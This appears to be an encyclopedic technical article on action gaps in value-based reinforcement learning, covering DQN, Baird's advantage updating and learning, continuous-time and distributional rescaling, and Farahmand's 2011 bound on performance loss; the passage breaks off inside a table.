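# Action gaps and approximation error in value-based reinforcement learning

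## Action values, errors and the choice of the best action

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow its actions. A value-based agent estimates how much reward each available action will bring in the long run and takes the action with the highest estimate. The action gap is the difference in true value between the best action and the second-best. The agent's estimates are never exact, and the wider the gap, the larger the errors can be before the agent chooses the wrong action. The idea goes back to work on control problems in the early 1990s. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) gave it a mathematical theory, and *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) introduced learning rules designed to widen the gap.

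### The decision problem and its values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $x$, takes one of a finite number of actions $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $x'$. The probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.37, and the weights on all future steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. This sum also determines how much small errors can accumulate.

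The action value $Q^\pi(x,a)$, or Q-value, is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then following policy $\pi$. The state value $V^\pi(x)$ is the same quantity when $\pi$ also picks the current action. $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the values under an optimal policy, so $V^*(x) = \max_a Q^*(x,a)$. Knowing $Q^*$ is enough to act optimally, because the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value in each state, is then optimal.

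$Q^*$ satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_b Q^*(x',b)\Big]$$

Here $r(x,a)$ is the average immediate reward, and the expectation is over possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The Bellman operator $T$ takes any table of action values $Q$, substitutes it into the right-hand side of the equation, and returns a new table $TQ$. Each application multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to $Q^*$ from any starting table. Convergence can be slow. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in error only after about 230 applications.

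Applying $T$ exactly requires the transition probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, works from single experiences. After each step the agent moves its old estimate a little way towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(x,a) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma \max_b Q(x',b)\big)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each update. With a separate table entry for every state and action, Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015, *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*). To keep trying every action, agents commonly follow an ε-greedy rule, taking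 a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise.

### The deep Q-network

A table of Q-values is impractical when the state is a screen of pixels, because almost no screen recurs. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes the last four frames of a video game, converted to greyscale and scaled down to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action, so a single pass ranks all the actions. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the Q-learning target, $r + \gamma \max_b Q(x',b)$.

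DQN uses two techniques to keep training stable. It stores recent experience in a replay memory (one million frames in 2013) and trains on random samples from it, because successive frames are nearly identical and learning from them in order makes the training data depend too heavily on the network's latest behaviour. The 2015 version added a target network, a second copy of the weights that computes the targets. This copy stays fixed for a set number of updates, and the current weights then replace it. Without it, every update to the estimates would also shift the targets they are trained to match.

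The test bed was the Atari benchmark, which *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced as a common interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games. Researchers usually report human-normalised scores, calculated as 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random), so random play scores 0% and a professional human tester scores 100%. Since *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), many experiments also add randomness through "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one.

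The 2013 network beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that the 2015 version beat them on 43 of 49 and scored above 75% of the human tester's level on more than half. Later agents score far higher, but DQN still matters for action gaps because many of the experiments use it as the baseline and change one part.

The squared error used in training measures how far each value is from its target, regardless of how the actions rank. An error of 0.1 adds the same amount to the loss whether the best action's value exceeds the next best by 10 or by 0.01, but it could change the agent's choice only in the second case.

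### The gap and the half-gap rule

Two actions can tie for best, so *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) defines the gap, there called the margin, as the value of the optimal actions minus the value of the best action that is not optimal. Ignoring ties between optimal actions makes sense because choosing between them loses no value, so it should not count as a hard choice. If all actions are equally good, the gap is set to zero.

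Action gaps vary widely within a single task. In Pong, the 2015 DQN gave every action a value of about 0.7 while the ball was on its way to the paddle, since any move still left time to return it. A moment later the value of "up" was still high, but that of "down" had fallen to −0.9 because moving down would now lose the ball.

Under the half-gap rule, estimation errors smaller than half the gap between the best action's value and the runner-up's cannot cause an action flip, in which a suboptimal action becomes the greedy one. For example, suppose the best action is worth 10 and the runner-up 9, a gap of 1. If every estimate is off by less than 0.5, the best action's estimate is above 9.5 and all the others are below it, so the greedy action is still the best one. Once the errors are below that threshold, reducing them further doesn't change which action is chosen in that state.

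Farahmand uses the rule in reverse. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value and the agent picks the worse of two actions, the gap between them is at most $2\varepsilon$. With more than two actions, the chosen action is worth at most $2\varepsilon$ less than the best.

The half-gap condition is sufficient for choosing the best action, but not necessary. An agent that overestimates the values of both actions by 100 can violate it by a wide margin and still choose correctly, because only the difference between the two errors can reverse the order. The condition is therefore much too strict when errors are similar across actions, as they may be when one network computes all the values from shared features.

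### Two sources of error

Bellemare and colleagues (2016) point out that the values of suboptimal actions do not matter when one can solve a problem exactly. These values matter when there is error, which has two sources.

Estimation error comes from learning from a limited number of samples. Rewards and next states vary by chance, so an average over a few samples usually differs from the true value. More data reduces this error. In the linear case that Hu and colleagues analyse, the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, so halving it takes four times as much data.

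Approximation error comes from the function class, the set of functions the agent can represent. Suppose an agent stores values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. If the true value function bends sharply inside a cell, the interpolation can't follow the bend without a finer grid, however much data the agent has. A neural network is far more flexible, but it uses one set of weights for millions of states, so an adjustment that improves the estimate for one state can worsen the estimate for another. Approximation error remains even when the environment has no randomness.

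In practice the two kinds of error occur together. Q-learning builds each target from the estimates at the next state, so both kinds spread from there to the states before it. The maximum in the target also adds an upward bias, known as overestimation, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that is too high. Fox and colleagues note that an action with a large gap can still look optimal if it leads to a region whose values are badly biased. This is consistent with the half-gap rule, because a large gap does not keep the errors below half its size.

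### What a narrow gap costs in one choice

In a state with two actions whose true values differ by a gap $g$, suppose each estimate equals the true value plus independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The difference between the two errors is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The worse action has the higher estimate when this difference exceeds $g$, which happens with probability $\Phi(-g/(\sqrt{2}\,s))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An agent that picks the worse action loses $g$ in value, so the expected loss from picking the action with the higher estimate is $g\,\Phi(-g/(\sqrt{2}\,s))$.

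| Gap | Chance of a flip | Expected one-step loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 47% | 0.05s |
| 0.5s | 36% | 0.18s |
| s | 24% | 0.24s |
| 2s | 8% | 0.16s |
| 4s | 0.2% | 0.01s |

At a gap of $0.1s$ the agent chooses almost at random, but a wrong choice loses very little. At $4s$ a wrong choice would lose much more, but the agent almost never makes one. The expected loss is largest at a gap just above $s$. Fox and colleagues describe the same pattern: noise hurts the greedy choice when the gap is about as large as the noise, and does little harm when the gap is much larger or much smaller. Farahmand illustrated the point in a talk with photographs of cheesecake, bara brith (a Welsh fruit loaf) and broccoli. The choice is easy even without exact values when one option is far better, and picking the wrong one is "not a big deal" when two are nearly as good.

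The calculation assumes independent Gaussian noise for convenience. Real errors have correlations and biases, and either can make the figures much larger or smaller. The peak in expected loss at intermediate gaps is more robust than the exact figures, because choosing the wrong action never loses more than the gap and becomes rare once the gap is several times the typical error.

### What it costs over a whole trajectory

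An agent makes thousands of choices, and the reassuring left end of the table does not survive the addition. An exact identity connects single mistakes to total loss. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $x_0$,

$$V^*(x_0) - V^\pi(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(V^*(x_t) - Q^*(x_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the policy's total loss relative to an optimal policy. Each term on the right is the shortfall of the action taken at step $t$, which is zero if the action is optimal and at least the action gap otherwise.

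To prove this, we substitute $r_t + \gamma V^*(x_{t+1})$, whose expected value is $Q^*(x_t,a_t)$, into the sum. The term $-\gamma V^*(x_1)$ from step 0 then cancels the $+\gamma V^*(x_1)$ from step 1, and the later terms cancel in the same way. This leaves $V^*(x_0)$ minus the discounted sum of rewards the policy collects, whose expectation is $V^\pi(x_0)$.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general form, now called the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies. It uses the advantage, $Q^\pi(x,a) - V^\pi(x)$, which measures how much better or worse an action is than following the policy. The shortfall above is the negative of the optimal policy's advantage. Kakade and Langford multiply their values by $1-\gamma$; *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*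 (2025) proves the lemma for the unscaled values used here.

The average is over the states that the flawed policy visits, which may differ from those an optimal policy would visit. When the agent's mistakes lead it into a bad region, its errors there add to the loss, even if it would have acted well elsewhere. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, each shortfall is at most $2\varepsilon$, and the identity then bounds the total loss by $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Farahmand's theorem gives a tighter bound of this kind for problems in which small gaps are rare.

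Many decisions with small gaps can have a larger total expected loss than one decision with a large gap. A single decision with a gap of 4s has an expected loss of about 0.01s. Suppose it is split into 40 consecutive decisions, each with a gap of 0.1s and the same noise in the estimates. Ignoring discounting over so short a stretch, the agent can still lose at most 4s in total. But it now chooses the wrong action almost half the time, so the expected loss is 40 times 0.047s, or about 1.9s, which is about 200 times the expected loss of the single decision.

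## Short time steps and vanishing gaps: Baird's work in the 1990s and its continuation

Small action gaps first drew attention in continuous control. A robot arm or an aircraft moves in continuous time, but its digital controller holds each action for one time step. Value-based agents often perform worse when the steps are shorter, because the action gap shrinks along with the step. This happens even though shorter steps should help, or at least do no harm. A controller that decides 60 times a second can copy one that decides once a second by repeating its actions.

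### How the gap shrinks

Suppose each action lasts for a time $\Delta t$. While the agent holds action $a$ in state $x$, it earns reward at a rate $r(x,a)$ and the state moves with velocity $F(x,a)$. Let $\gamma$ now be the discount per second, so that the discount over one step is $\gamma^{\Delta t}$. For a short step the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q^*(x,a) \approx r(x,a)\,\Delta t + \gamma^{\Delta t}\,V^*\big(x + F(x,a)\,\Delta t\big)$$

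If $V^*$ is smooth, the value of the next state is about $V^*(x) + \nabla V^*(x)\cdot F(x,a)\,\Delta t$, and $\gamma^{\Delta t}$ is about $1 + \Delta t \ln\gamma$. Multiplying out and dropping the terms in $\Delta t^2$ gives

$$Q^*(x,a) \approx V^*(x) + \Delta t\,\big[\,r(x,a) + \nabla V^*(x)\cdot F(x,a) + V^*(x)\ln\gamma\,\big]$$

The best action has $Q^* = V^*$, so its bracket is zero. For a worse action the bracket is a negative number $-\lambda(x,a)$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the agent loses value while it holds that action. The shortfall $V^* - Q^*$ is therefore about $\lambda\,\Delta t$. It halves whenever the step halves, while $V^*$ settles at a fixed value. An agent that learns $Q^*$ at a fine time scale has to detect tiny differences between action values that have a large common part.

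Smaller gaps also reduce the loss from each mistake, but the number of decisions in a given stretch of time grows as $1/\Delta t$. By the identity for total loss in the previous section, an agent that always picks the worse action therefore loses the same amount per second at any step length. As the gap falls below the errors in the agent's estimates, the agent picks the worse action more often, so its loss per second rises.

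For example, suppose there are two actions and the better one earns reward at 1 per second. The loss rate $\lambda$ is 0.5 per second in every state, and the discount is 0.99 per second. Each estimate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, only a thousandth of the state value.

| | 1 decision a second | 60 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| State value | 100 | about 100 |
| Action gap | 0.5 | 0.0083 |
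| Chance of a flip | 0.02% | 48% |
| Expected loss per decision | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| Discounted number of decisions | 100 | 5,970 |
| Expected total loss | 0.01 | 24 |

Always choosing wrongly would lose 50 at either rate, and tossing a coin would lose 25. The faster agent therefore does barely better than a coin toss, even though its estimates are exactly as accurate as the slower agent's. The example again assumes independent noise. The problem would disappear if the error in the *difference* between the two estimates shrank in proportion to $\Delta t$, but nothing in ordinary Q-learning makes it do so.

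### Advantage updating

Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, a technical report for the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory, made this argument and worked it through on a control problem with a known solution. The state $x$ is a single number, the action $u$ is its velocity, and the reward rate is $-x^2-u^2$, so the controller has to bring $x$ to zero without moving too fast. With no discounting and very short steps, the formulas in the report reduce to

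$$V^*(x) = -x^2, \qquad Q^*(x,u) \approx -x^2 - \Delta t\,(x+u)^2$$

The best action is $u=-x$. At $\Delta t = 0.0001$, with states and actions between −1 and 1, the part of $Q^*$ that depends on the action is at most 0.0004 in size, while the part that depends only on the state ranges up to 1, so a plot of $Q^*$ looks flat across the actions.

Baird's remedy was to store two functions. One is the state value $V$. The other is the advantage divided by the step length:

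$$A^*(x,u) = \frac{Q^*(x,u) - V^*(x)}{\Delta t}$$

In the example this is $-(x+u)^2$, which keeps its shape however short the step. Advantage updating learns the two functions together. After a step from $x$ to $x'$ with reward $R$, the agent computes $(R + \gamma^{\Delta t}V(x') - V(x))/\Delta t$, the rate at which the outcome was better or worse than $V$ predicted. It adds this to the current largest advantage in the state and moves $A(x,u)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the sum. If the largest advantage in the state changes as a result, $V(x)$ moves in the same direction. A separate normalising update, which needs no new experience, pulls the largest advantage in each state back towards zero. Without it, the advantages could drift far up in one state and down in another. The choice of actions would stay the same, but $A$ would become as hard for a network to fit as $Q^*$.

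When the learning rate for $V$ equals $\alpha\,\Delta t$ and the agent makes no normalising updates, $V + (A - \max_u A)\,\Delta t$ changes exactly as a table of Q-values would under Q-learning. Splitting the values into $V$ and $A$ therefore makes no difference for an exact table under those settings, and any benefit has to come from how a function approximator fits and stores the two parts. Baird used the equivalence to prove convergence to an optimal policy for a finite table. He left the case where learning and normalising updates both continue forever for a later paper.

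Baird's simulations compared the two methods on the control problem, using quadratic functions with a few adjustable weights. He ran 100 learners in parallel and counted the updates until the average error in the policy's single coefficient fell below 0.001.

| Time step | Q-learning | Advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |
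| 0.0000003 | 34,678,545 | 216 |

Q-learning needed roughly $10/\Delta t$ updates, even though Baird tuned its learning rate more carefully than those of advantage updating. With heavy noise in the rewards and a step of 0.1, advantage updating was about seven times faster. The quadratic functions could represent the exact solution, so there was no approximation error in the strict sense. The policy under Q-learning is a ratio of two weights, both about as small as $\Delta t$, and training has to get each right to within a small fraction of $\Delta t$.

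The constant count of 216 updates makes the method look better than it would in practice, because Baird drew a new random state for every update. The learner therefore saw the whole range of states at any step length. A real controller with a step of 0.0000003 would hardly have moved after 216 steps.

Harmon, Baird and Klopf, in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, extended the comparison to a two-player game in which a missile chases a plane in two dimensions. Each player chooses its acceleration. The score is a running total of the squared distance between them, plus a penalty for the missile's acceleration, minus a penalty twice as heavy for the plane's. The missile tries to minimise this total and the plane tries to maximise it, so the learning rule looks for the minimax action instead of the maximum. The experiment used four time steps from 0.05 down to 0.00005, with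 40,000 updates and ten random starts at each.

Advantage updating in its original form was so unstable here that it gave no usable results. The version that worked used residual gradients, which adjust the weights to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation while accounting for the target side's dependence on the weights. This version worked with a single learning rate at all four time-step lengths, and its final policy error was always lower than that of either form of Q-learning. Q-learning's error grew as the time step shrank. For its residual-gradient form, the best learning rate at the two shortest time steps was zero, so any training gave a worse result than none. In runs of several million steps, the weights of ordinary Q-learning grew without limit, while residual-gradient advantage updating found the correct policy to three significant digits. The simulated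 plane also learned to turn towards the missile at first to end up farther away, a manoeuvre that pilots sometimes use.

Storing advantages separately removes the dependence on the step length, but the failure of the original form shows that it does not prevent the instability that can arise when an approximator learns from its own estimates.

### Advantage learning

Advantage updating needs two functions, three learning rates and the extra normalising step. Baird's later rule, advantage learning, manages with one function. Harmon and Baird (1996), in *Residual advantage learning applied to a differential game*, moved the pursuit problem over to it, and Baird (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning Through Gradient Descent*, his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, is the usual reference. Its operator acts on a function $Q$, with $V(x) = \max_b Q(x,b)$ as before:

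$$(T_K Q)(x,a) = \frac{1}{K}\Big[R(x,a) + \gamma^{\Delta t}\,\mathbb{E}\,V(x') + (K-1)\,V(x)\Big], \qquad K = C\,\Delta t$$

Here $R(x,a)$ is the average reward over one step and $C$ is a constant the designer picks. At $K=1$ the last term vanishes, leaving the ordinary Bellman operator.

To see where repeated updates can settle, suppose $T_K Q = Q$ and take the maximum over actions on both sides. Multiplying by $K$ gives $K\,V(x) = \max_a\big[R(x,a) + \gamma^{\Delta t}\,\mathbb{E}\,V(x')\big] + (K-1)\,V(x)$. The terms in $K$ cancel, what remains is the Bellman equation, and so $V = V^*$. Putting this back into the operator yields

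$$Q(x,a) = V^*(x) - \frac{V^*(x) - Q^*(x,a)}{K}$$

State values are unchanged, and every shortfall is $1/K$ times as large. Since the shortfall in $Q^*$ is about $\lambda\,\Delta t$ and $K = C\,\Delta t$, the new gap is about $\lambda/C$, which does not depend on $\Delta t$. In the example above, with $C=1$, the stored gap at 60 decisions a second goes from 0.0083 back to 0.5. The version Bellemare and colleagues used in 2016 has the same final gaps when its coefficient $\alpha$ equals $1-K$, and they proved that it preserves optimality.

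Because of the division by $K$, one full application of $T_K$ changes the state value by $1/K$ times as much as the Bellman operator would, which is 60 times as much in the example. This follows from subtracting $V(x)$ from the maximum of $T_K Q$ over actions. Full updates can overshoot badly, so the learning rate has to shrink roughly in proportion to $K$. The division also multiplies random variation in the sampled reward and next state by $1/K$.

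### Deep networks at high frame rates

Baird tested his methods on quadratic functions. Twenty-five years later Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, studied the same problem with deep networks. They proved that, for deterministic systems with smooth value functions and any fixed policy, $Q$ equals $V$ plus a term of order $\Delta t$. In the limit $Q$ no longer depends on the action, so it can't be used to choose between actions, and Q-learning has no continuous-time version. They also proved that the rescaled advantage has a limit, which still shows where a better policy would differ from the current one. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, credit Jia and Zhou with the corresponding result for systems with continuous random noise.

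Their algorithm, Deep Advantage Updating, trains one network for $V$ and another, $\bar A$, for the advantages, and combines them as

$$Q(x,a) = V(x) + \Delta t\,\big(\bar A(x,a) - \max_b \bar A(x,b)\big)$$

The subtraction makes the best action's advantage exactly zero, so Baird's normalising updates are no longer needed. The discount must also change with the step length, to $\gamma^{\Delta t}$ per step, because keeping a discount of 0.99 per decision while going from 1 to 60 decisions a second cuts the planning horizon from about 100 seconds to under 2. Learning rates must be proportional to $\Delta t$. If they shrink faster, the weights never leave their starting values, and if they shrink more slowly, the weights can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time.

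Exploration also suffers when time steps are short. Under an ε-greedy rule, a random action lasts only one step, and over many short steps the random pushes average out. Tallec and colleagues proved that the agent's path converges to a deterministic one as $\Delta t$ goes to zero, so the agent stops exploring. Their algorithm instead adds noise to the advantages before picking the action with the largest one, and this noise persists from one step to the next.

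They tested Deep Advantage Updating on simulated control tasks, with five runs per setting. The baselines were DQN for discrete actions and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a relative of Q-learning, for continuous actions. They rescaled the baselines' discount too, so that shorter steps did not make those methods more short-sighted. Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably at all step lengths on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant. With shorter steps, DDPG got worse on the ant and on Half-Cheetah, a running robot, and became more erratic on the pendulum. Deep Advantage Updating's results on Half-Cheetah also changed with the step length. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the results were too noisy to show a pattern.

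Tallec and colleagues suspect that jumps in the value function explain the Half-Cheetah result, since the robot can get stuck moving on its head or its back. The derivation above needs $V^*$ to be smooth, but for a pendulum it is not smooth everywhere. From some positions the pendulum can swing straight up, and from neighbouring ones it first has to swing back and forth. At the border between them, one very short action can decide which side the pendulum ends up on, so the gap stays large at any frame rate. The replay memory Tallec and colleagues used also held the same number of transitions at every step length, so it covered less physical time at short steps.

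### When the dynamics are random

Over a short time $h$, a steady push shifts a system's state by an amount proportional to $h$, whereas continuous random noise typically shifts it by an amount proportional to $\sqrt h$, which is much larger when $h$ is small. Wiltzer and colleagues studied how this affects distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the whole probability distribution of its return and not only the mean. They compared the return distributions of two actions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a broad class of problems this distance shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt h$, and in some problems no faster, while the difference in means shrinks like $h$.

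One of their examples shows how Baird's rescaling amplifies noise. Action 0 leaves the state where it is, and action 1 pushes it upwards at speed 10 with added random noise. The reward rate equals the state, and the horizon is 10 seconds. Taking action 1 for a time $h$ and action 0 afterwards raises the expected return by about $100h$, and with noise of unit strength the standard deviation of the return is about $10\sqrt h$. Baird's rescaling divides by $h$, which keeps the expected gain at about 100 but raises the standard deviation to about $10/\sqrt h$. That is about 316 at a thousand decisions a second and 10,000 at a million.

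Rescaling doesn't change this ratio because it multiplies the mean and the spread by the same factor. Reducing the standard error of an average to the size of the mean takes about 10 samples at the slower rate and 10,000 at the faster one. Larger stored gaps help with errors from fitting a network, but when the uncertainty comes from the samples, they add no information about which action is better. Tallec and colleagues had also noticed a sign of this, since the variance of their rescaled updates grows as $1/\Delta t$ in random environments.

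Wiltzer and colleagues propose a distributional counterpart of the advantage, which they call the superiority. They compute it by taking the difference, at each quantile, between the action's return distribution and the policy's. Dividing the superiority by $\sqrt h$ keeps its spread steady as the time step $h$ shrinks, while its mean shrinks only like $\sqrt h$. At any fixed $h$, this rescaling doesn't change how the actions rank, whether by mean or by a measure of risk.

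They tested the idea in simulated option trading, with ten random seeds on each of ten market models fitted to different stocks. The agent that used the $\sqrt h$ scaling beat every competitor at all but the two lowest trading frequencies, where it came close to the best. The competitors included Deep Advantage Updating and QR-DQN, a standard distributional agent. Three methods that estimated an advantage divided by $h$ behaved almost identically to one another, and their results were inconsistent. At 35 decisions a second, the new agent identified ending the episode at once, for a return of zero, as the worse choice in the starting state. QR-DQN had trouble doing this.

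The trading test covers one domain, so it doesn't show which scaling is better in general. Dividing by $\Delta t$ worked on most of the deterministic robots in the 2019 tests, where samples have little noise. The trading results suggest that $\sqrt{\Delta t}$ is safer when noise dominates.

Baird's other idea, separating what the actions share from what distinguishes them, has continued in work that does not use the time step. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) add a fixed layer to the end of a Q-network. The network outputs one small number $z$ per action, and in the default setting the layer computes each Q-value as that action's $z$ plus the sum of all the $z$'s in the state. An update to one action therefore also moves the others. With four actions, the values of the other three rise by 6 units for every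 7 that the chosen action gains, so the level they share moves much faster than the differences between them. Added to DQN on 57 Atari games, the layer improved aggregate scores, widened the action gaps and reduced overestimation. However, it leaves the differences between the $z$'s unchanged, so the network would still have to learn smaller differences as the time step shrinks.

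## How the distribution of gaps bounds lost performance: Farahmand's theorem of 2011

Until 2011, the standard bound on a greedy agent's performance loss was proportional to the largest error in its value estimates and did not depend on action gaps. Farahmand showed that the loss can shrink much faster than the error, at a rate that depends on how rare small gaps are.

### The classical bound

In the early 1990s researchers were replacing tables of values with function approximators, and it was not obvious that a small error in the values could do only limited damage. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, gave a short proof that it could. Suppose an estimate of $V^*$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. The agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, and it takes the action that looks best one step ahead. Then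 from every starting state

$$V^*(x) - V^{\hat\pi}(x) \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the agent's greedy policy. The proof looks at the state where the loss $L$ is largest. The agent's choice there costs at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$, and the loss from the next state on is at most $L$ again, discounted once. So $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which rearranges to the bound. Bertsekas had published a slightly looser version in 1987. For an agent that works from estimated Q-values the bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the same figure that the identity for total loss gave earlier. In both cases the agent does no worse than one that gives up about $2\varepsilon$ at every step.

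Singh and Yee gave two cautions about their bound. First, computing $\varepsilon$ requires knowing $V^*$. One can instead compute $\delta$, the largest change that a single exact Bellman update makes to the estimate, and use the fact that $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, but this substitution introduces a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound becomes almost $20{,}000\,\delta$. Second, a policy that loses little discounted reward can still fail completely at the task. If the only reward lies at a distant goal and the discount is heavy, a policy that never reaches the goal loses very little discounted reward.

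The classical bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Li (2022) gives a two-state example in the seminar slides *Action-gap in Reinforcement Learning*. In state 1 the agent can stay, for a reward of $\varepsilon$, or move to state 2, for a reward of $2\varepsilon$. State 2 gives a reward of $2\varepsilon$ at every step for ever, so both states have the same optimal value. Now let the estimate be $\varepsilon$ too high in state 1 and $\varepsilon$ too low in state 2. Moving gives $\varepsilon$ more immediate reward, but the errors raise the estimated return from staying by $2\gamma\varepsilon$ relative to moving. If $\gamma$ is above one half, the agent stays for ever and loses $\varepsilon$ at each step, about half of what the bound allows. Lowering the reward for staying to just above $2(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ brings the loss arbitrarily close to the bound.

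Li points out, however, that the example changes with $\varepsilon$. The gap in state 1 is about as large as the error, so each error size needs its own problem. In any fixed problem of this kind, the gap stays the same as the error falls, and once the error is small enough, the agent moves to state 2 and loses no performance.

### The loss on a 500-state chain

Practitioners had similarly seen that agents often came very close to optimal performance while their value estimates were still far off. One of Farahmand's examples is mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Agents could solve it in the optimal number of steps with poor estimates.

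Farahmand measured the effect on a chain walk with a discount of 0.95, in which an agent moves along a line of 500 states and its moves have random outcomes. He ran value iteration, which applies the Bellman operator repeatedly, and after each of 100 iterations he compared the largest error in the Q-values with the average loss of the greedy policy. After $k$ iterations, the error had shrunk like $\gamma^k$, as theory predicted. The loss shrank faster, roughly like $\gamma^{1.85k}$, although the classical bound suggests the same rate for both. Over 100 iterations, those rates cut the error by a factor of about 170 and the loss by about 13,000.

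The loss was therefore roughly proportional to the error raised to the power 1.85. This is one small problem, and the only error came from stopping the iteration early, with no sampling or function approximator. The result matters mainly because the theorem explains it.

### Action-gap regularity

With two actions the gap in state $x$ is $g(x) = |Q^*(x,1) - Q^*(x,2)|$. Let $\rho^*$ be the distribution over states that an optimal policy settles into in the long run. A problem has action-gap regularity $\zeta \ge 0$ if there is a constant $c_g$ such that, for every $t > 0$,

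$$P_{\rho^*}\big(0 < g(X) \le t\big) \le c_g\,t^{\zeta}$$

The left side is the share of time that the optimal policy spends in states whose gap is positive but no larger than $t$. A larger $\zeta$ means this share shrinks faster as $t$ goes to zero, so near-ties are rarer.

A simple example shows how different values of $\zeta$ arise. Suppose the state is a position between 0 and 1, the optimal policy visits all positions evenly, and the best action changes from left to right at 0.5.

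- If the gap grows in proportion to the distance from 0.5, with slope 1, the share of positions with a gap of at most $t$ is $2t$, so $\zeta = 1$.
- If it grows as the square of the distance, a wide band of positions is nearly tied. The share is $2\sqrt t$, and $\zeta$ is only ½.
- If the gap never falls below some minimum, as when the value of one action jumps at the border, the condition holds for every $\zeta$, with a constant that depends on $\zeta$.

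Every problem satisfies the condition with $\zeta = 0$ and $c_g = 1$, because a probability is never above 1. Farahmand's plot of the gap distribution for the chain walk shows that very few states have a gap near zero.

Farahmand took the idea from classification theory, where Mammen, Tsybakov and others had studied a "low-noise" condition, under which few inputs have two almost equally likely labels. A classifier only has to pick the more likely label for each input, so under this condition it can classify well long before its probability estimates are exact. Choosing between two actions has the same structure, and the action gap corresponds to the distance of a label's probability from one half.

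### The theorem

Let $\hat Q$ be any estimate of $Q^*$, however the agent came by it, and let $\hat\pi$ be its greedy policy. The loss is the average of $V^*(x) - V^{\hat\pi}(x)$ over starting states that one draws from a distribution $\rho$. Farahmand's Theorem 1 states that, with two actions and action-gap regularity $\zeta$,

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\hat\pi;\rho) \le 2^{1+\zeta}\,c_g\,C(\rho,\rho^*)\;\|\hat Q - Q^*\|_\infty^{1+\zeta}$$

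The last factor is the largest error in any state and action, raised to the power $1+\zeta$. The factor $C(\rho,\rho^*)$ is the concentrability coefficient, which accounts for the difference between the states an agent may visit and the states the optimal policy visits. For a policy $\pi$ and a number of steps $m$, let $c(m;\pi)$ be the largest ratio, over all states, between the probability of being there after $m$ steps of $\pi$ and the probability under $\rho^*$. Then

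$$C(\rho,\rho^*) = \sup_\pi \sum_{m\ge0}\gamma^m c(m;\pi)$$

If after ten steps some policy $\pi$ is certain to be in a state where the optimal policy spends 0.1% of its time, then $c(10;\pi)$ is at least 1,000. Every ratio $c(m;\pi)$ is at least 1 because both distributions add up to 1, so $C$ is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With $c_g = 1$, the factor in front of $C$ is $(2\varepsilon)^{1+\zeta}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error:

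| | Largest error 0.1 | Largest error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $\zeta = 0$ (no assumption) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
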